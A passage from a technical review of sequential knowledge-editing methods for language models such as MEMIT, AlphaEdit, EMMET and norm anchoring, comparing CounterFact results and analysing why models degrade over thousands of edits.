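An editor can also limit how probable it makes each new answer. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that the search for v* often continues long after the new answer has become the most probable one. When an unedited Llama-3-8B recalls a fact correctly, it gives the answer an average probability of 0.49, whereas EMMET's edits raised the probability of the new answer to 0.99. The team therefore stopped the search as soon as the new answer ranked first after every prefix. The table shows the effect of stopping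 early in Llama-3-8B after editing 10,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100.

| Method | Probability, full search | Probability, early stop | Overall score, full search | Overall score, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.41 | 50.1 | 57.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.75 | 0.33 | 61.9 | 72.8 |
| EMMET | 0.99 | 0.61 | 66.0 | 74.4 |

Early stopping helped every method and cut the time per edit by 39 to 76 per cent across the models tested. It also delayed the loss of general abilities with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but made little difference to it with EMMET. A shorter residual would delay this loss even if overfitting did no other harm, because the disturbance depends on the square of the residual's length. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since EMMET produced the most extreme probabilities and still had the highest overall score.

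ENCORE, the full method of Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, also constrains the norm of the edited matrix. A simple example of how such a constraint interacts with the covariance is a penalty γ|Δ|² on the weight change, added to MEMIT's objective. It replaces λC with λC + γI, which increases the penalty on changes in directions that ordinary keys hardly use. They report that ENCORE made 10,000 edits with no loss of performance on their six language tasks.

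*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* constrains v* instead. Its method first makes trial edits in the unedited model to find the typical length of v*, then rescales every later v* to that length without changing its direction. Under the same empirical assumptions as before, the squared norm now approaches a finite limit, because old values reduce it more as they get longer, while new values keep the same length. The table shows scores after 20,877 CounterFact edits, made one at a time.

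| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| | MEMIT | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| | Norm anchoring | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unedited | 12.6 | 15.3 | 86.2 |
| | MEMIT | 51.3 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| | Norm anchoring | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

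Anchoring prevented the collapse, but in Llama-3-8B the neighbourhood score still fell by 29 points. Keeping v* at a normal length doesn't stop an edit from affecting similar subjects, and these effects can add up over thousands of edits even without runaway growth.

Other methods adjust the weights after computing an edit. PRUNE limits the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. As Xu and colleagues describe the argument, a rising condition number limits the model's general abilities during sequential editing. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) instead measures how evenly the neurons' weight vectors are spread over different directions. Editing failures coincided with large fluctuations in this measure, and the paper's method, SPHERE, is meant to keep it stable.

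Both explanations rest on properties that change as a model fails, and these changes could be symptoms of the failure as easily as causes. Liu and colleagues applied PRUNE, SPHERE and two similar methods to a history-agnostic version of AlphaEdit in Llama-3. All four delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits. This is consistent with their mathematical argument that worst-case growth stays linear if a correction only shrinks each update.

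### Running normalisation

Several other editors use statistics that they update throughout the sequence. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies three of these, UltraEdit, RLEdit and MALMEN. For each fact, they record the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They subtract a running mean from every entry and divide by a running standard deviation. UltraEdit then calculates the weight change by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

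Normalising the inputs this way resembles diagonal whitening, but the statistics come from the edited facts instead of ordinary text. Dividing the gradients by their current spread probably also keeps the requested changes about the same size as the model drifts, which would weaken the feedback between values and weights.

Ma and colleagues tested UltraEdit and RLEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20,000 edits in 200 batches. Performance collapsed when they removed the normalisation. The editor also did worse on facts in the second half of the sequence when it skipped the first half than when it processed both. Earlier edits are usually harmful, but here they improved the statistics that later edits relied on.

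Their theory attributes this benefit to better estimation. With a constant batch size, running averages that include r earlier batches are about as accurate as averages started from scratch would be r steps later. As editing continues, the upper bound on the error in the mean falls to zero, but the bound on the error in the covariance does not, because one of its terms approaches a constant.

These bounds assume that the changes in the true mean and covariance of the gradients shrink fast enough for the total drift to be finite. That assumes much of the stability the theory is meant to explain. Ma and colleagues support the assumption by showing that their running estimates change less over time. But each new batch has a smaller weight in a running average than the one before, so the average moves less at each step even if the true values keep drifting at a constant rate. The ablation is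 stronger evidence that normalisation matters.

Normalisation doesn't guarantee stability when edits are made one at a time. Liu, Zhu and colleagues obtained an efficacy of 60.1 with UltraEdit and 65.4 with RLEdit after the full CounterFact sequence in Llama-3-8B. By the stricter measure in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, RLEdit succeeded on 88.0 per cent of facts after 300 single edits and on none after 6,000. A batch of 100 facts provides much more information about the current gradients than a single fact does, and editing in such batches takes one-hundredth as many updates.

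### Metric, history or values

Batch editing uses the same C and holds up at 10,000 edits, at least on the language tests that Liu and colleagues used, so a wrong metric alone probably doesn't explain the degradation. *Norm Anchors* also shows, in its Euclidean analysis, that replacing C with the identity doesn't prevent runaway growth. The metric can still affect which abilities survive. After 5,000 sequential edits, Qwen3-8B kept far more of its arithmetic with Moir's matrix than with the Wikipedia matrix.

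There is stronger evidence that models degrade because the editor doesn't account for earlier edits. Liu and colleagues combined the three kinds of editor into one formula, with one setting for the weight on past keys and another for the subtraction of earlier changes. Raising the first setting gradually made Llama-3 more stable, and raising the second brought it closer to the batch result.

Yet norm anchoring worked for twice as many edits by controlling only the length of v*. This suggests that small errors accumulate when updates don't account for earlier edits, and that the growing length of v* then turns those errors into a collapse. Stopping either process might be enough to keep a model working for thousands of edits, although anchoring alone damaged neighbouring facts much more than one would want.

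The experiment that computed v* from the edited model complicates this account, because its targets could drift but the model stayed stable for 10,000 edits and learned more facts than with fixed targets. The editor had the full history and recomputed the weights from the original ones after every edit, so drifting targets may be harmful only when the editor also starts each edit from weights that have drifted. Testing norm anchoring and the batch-equivalent method separately and together, on the same model and with the same C, would show how much each contributes.
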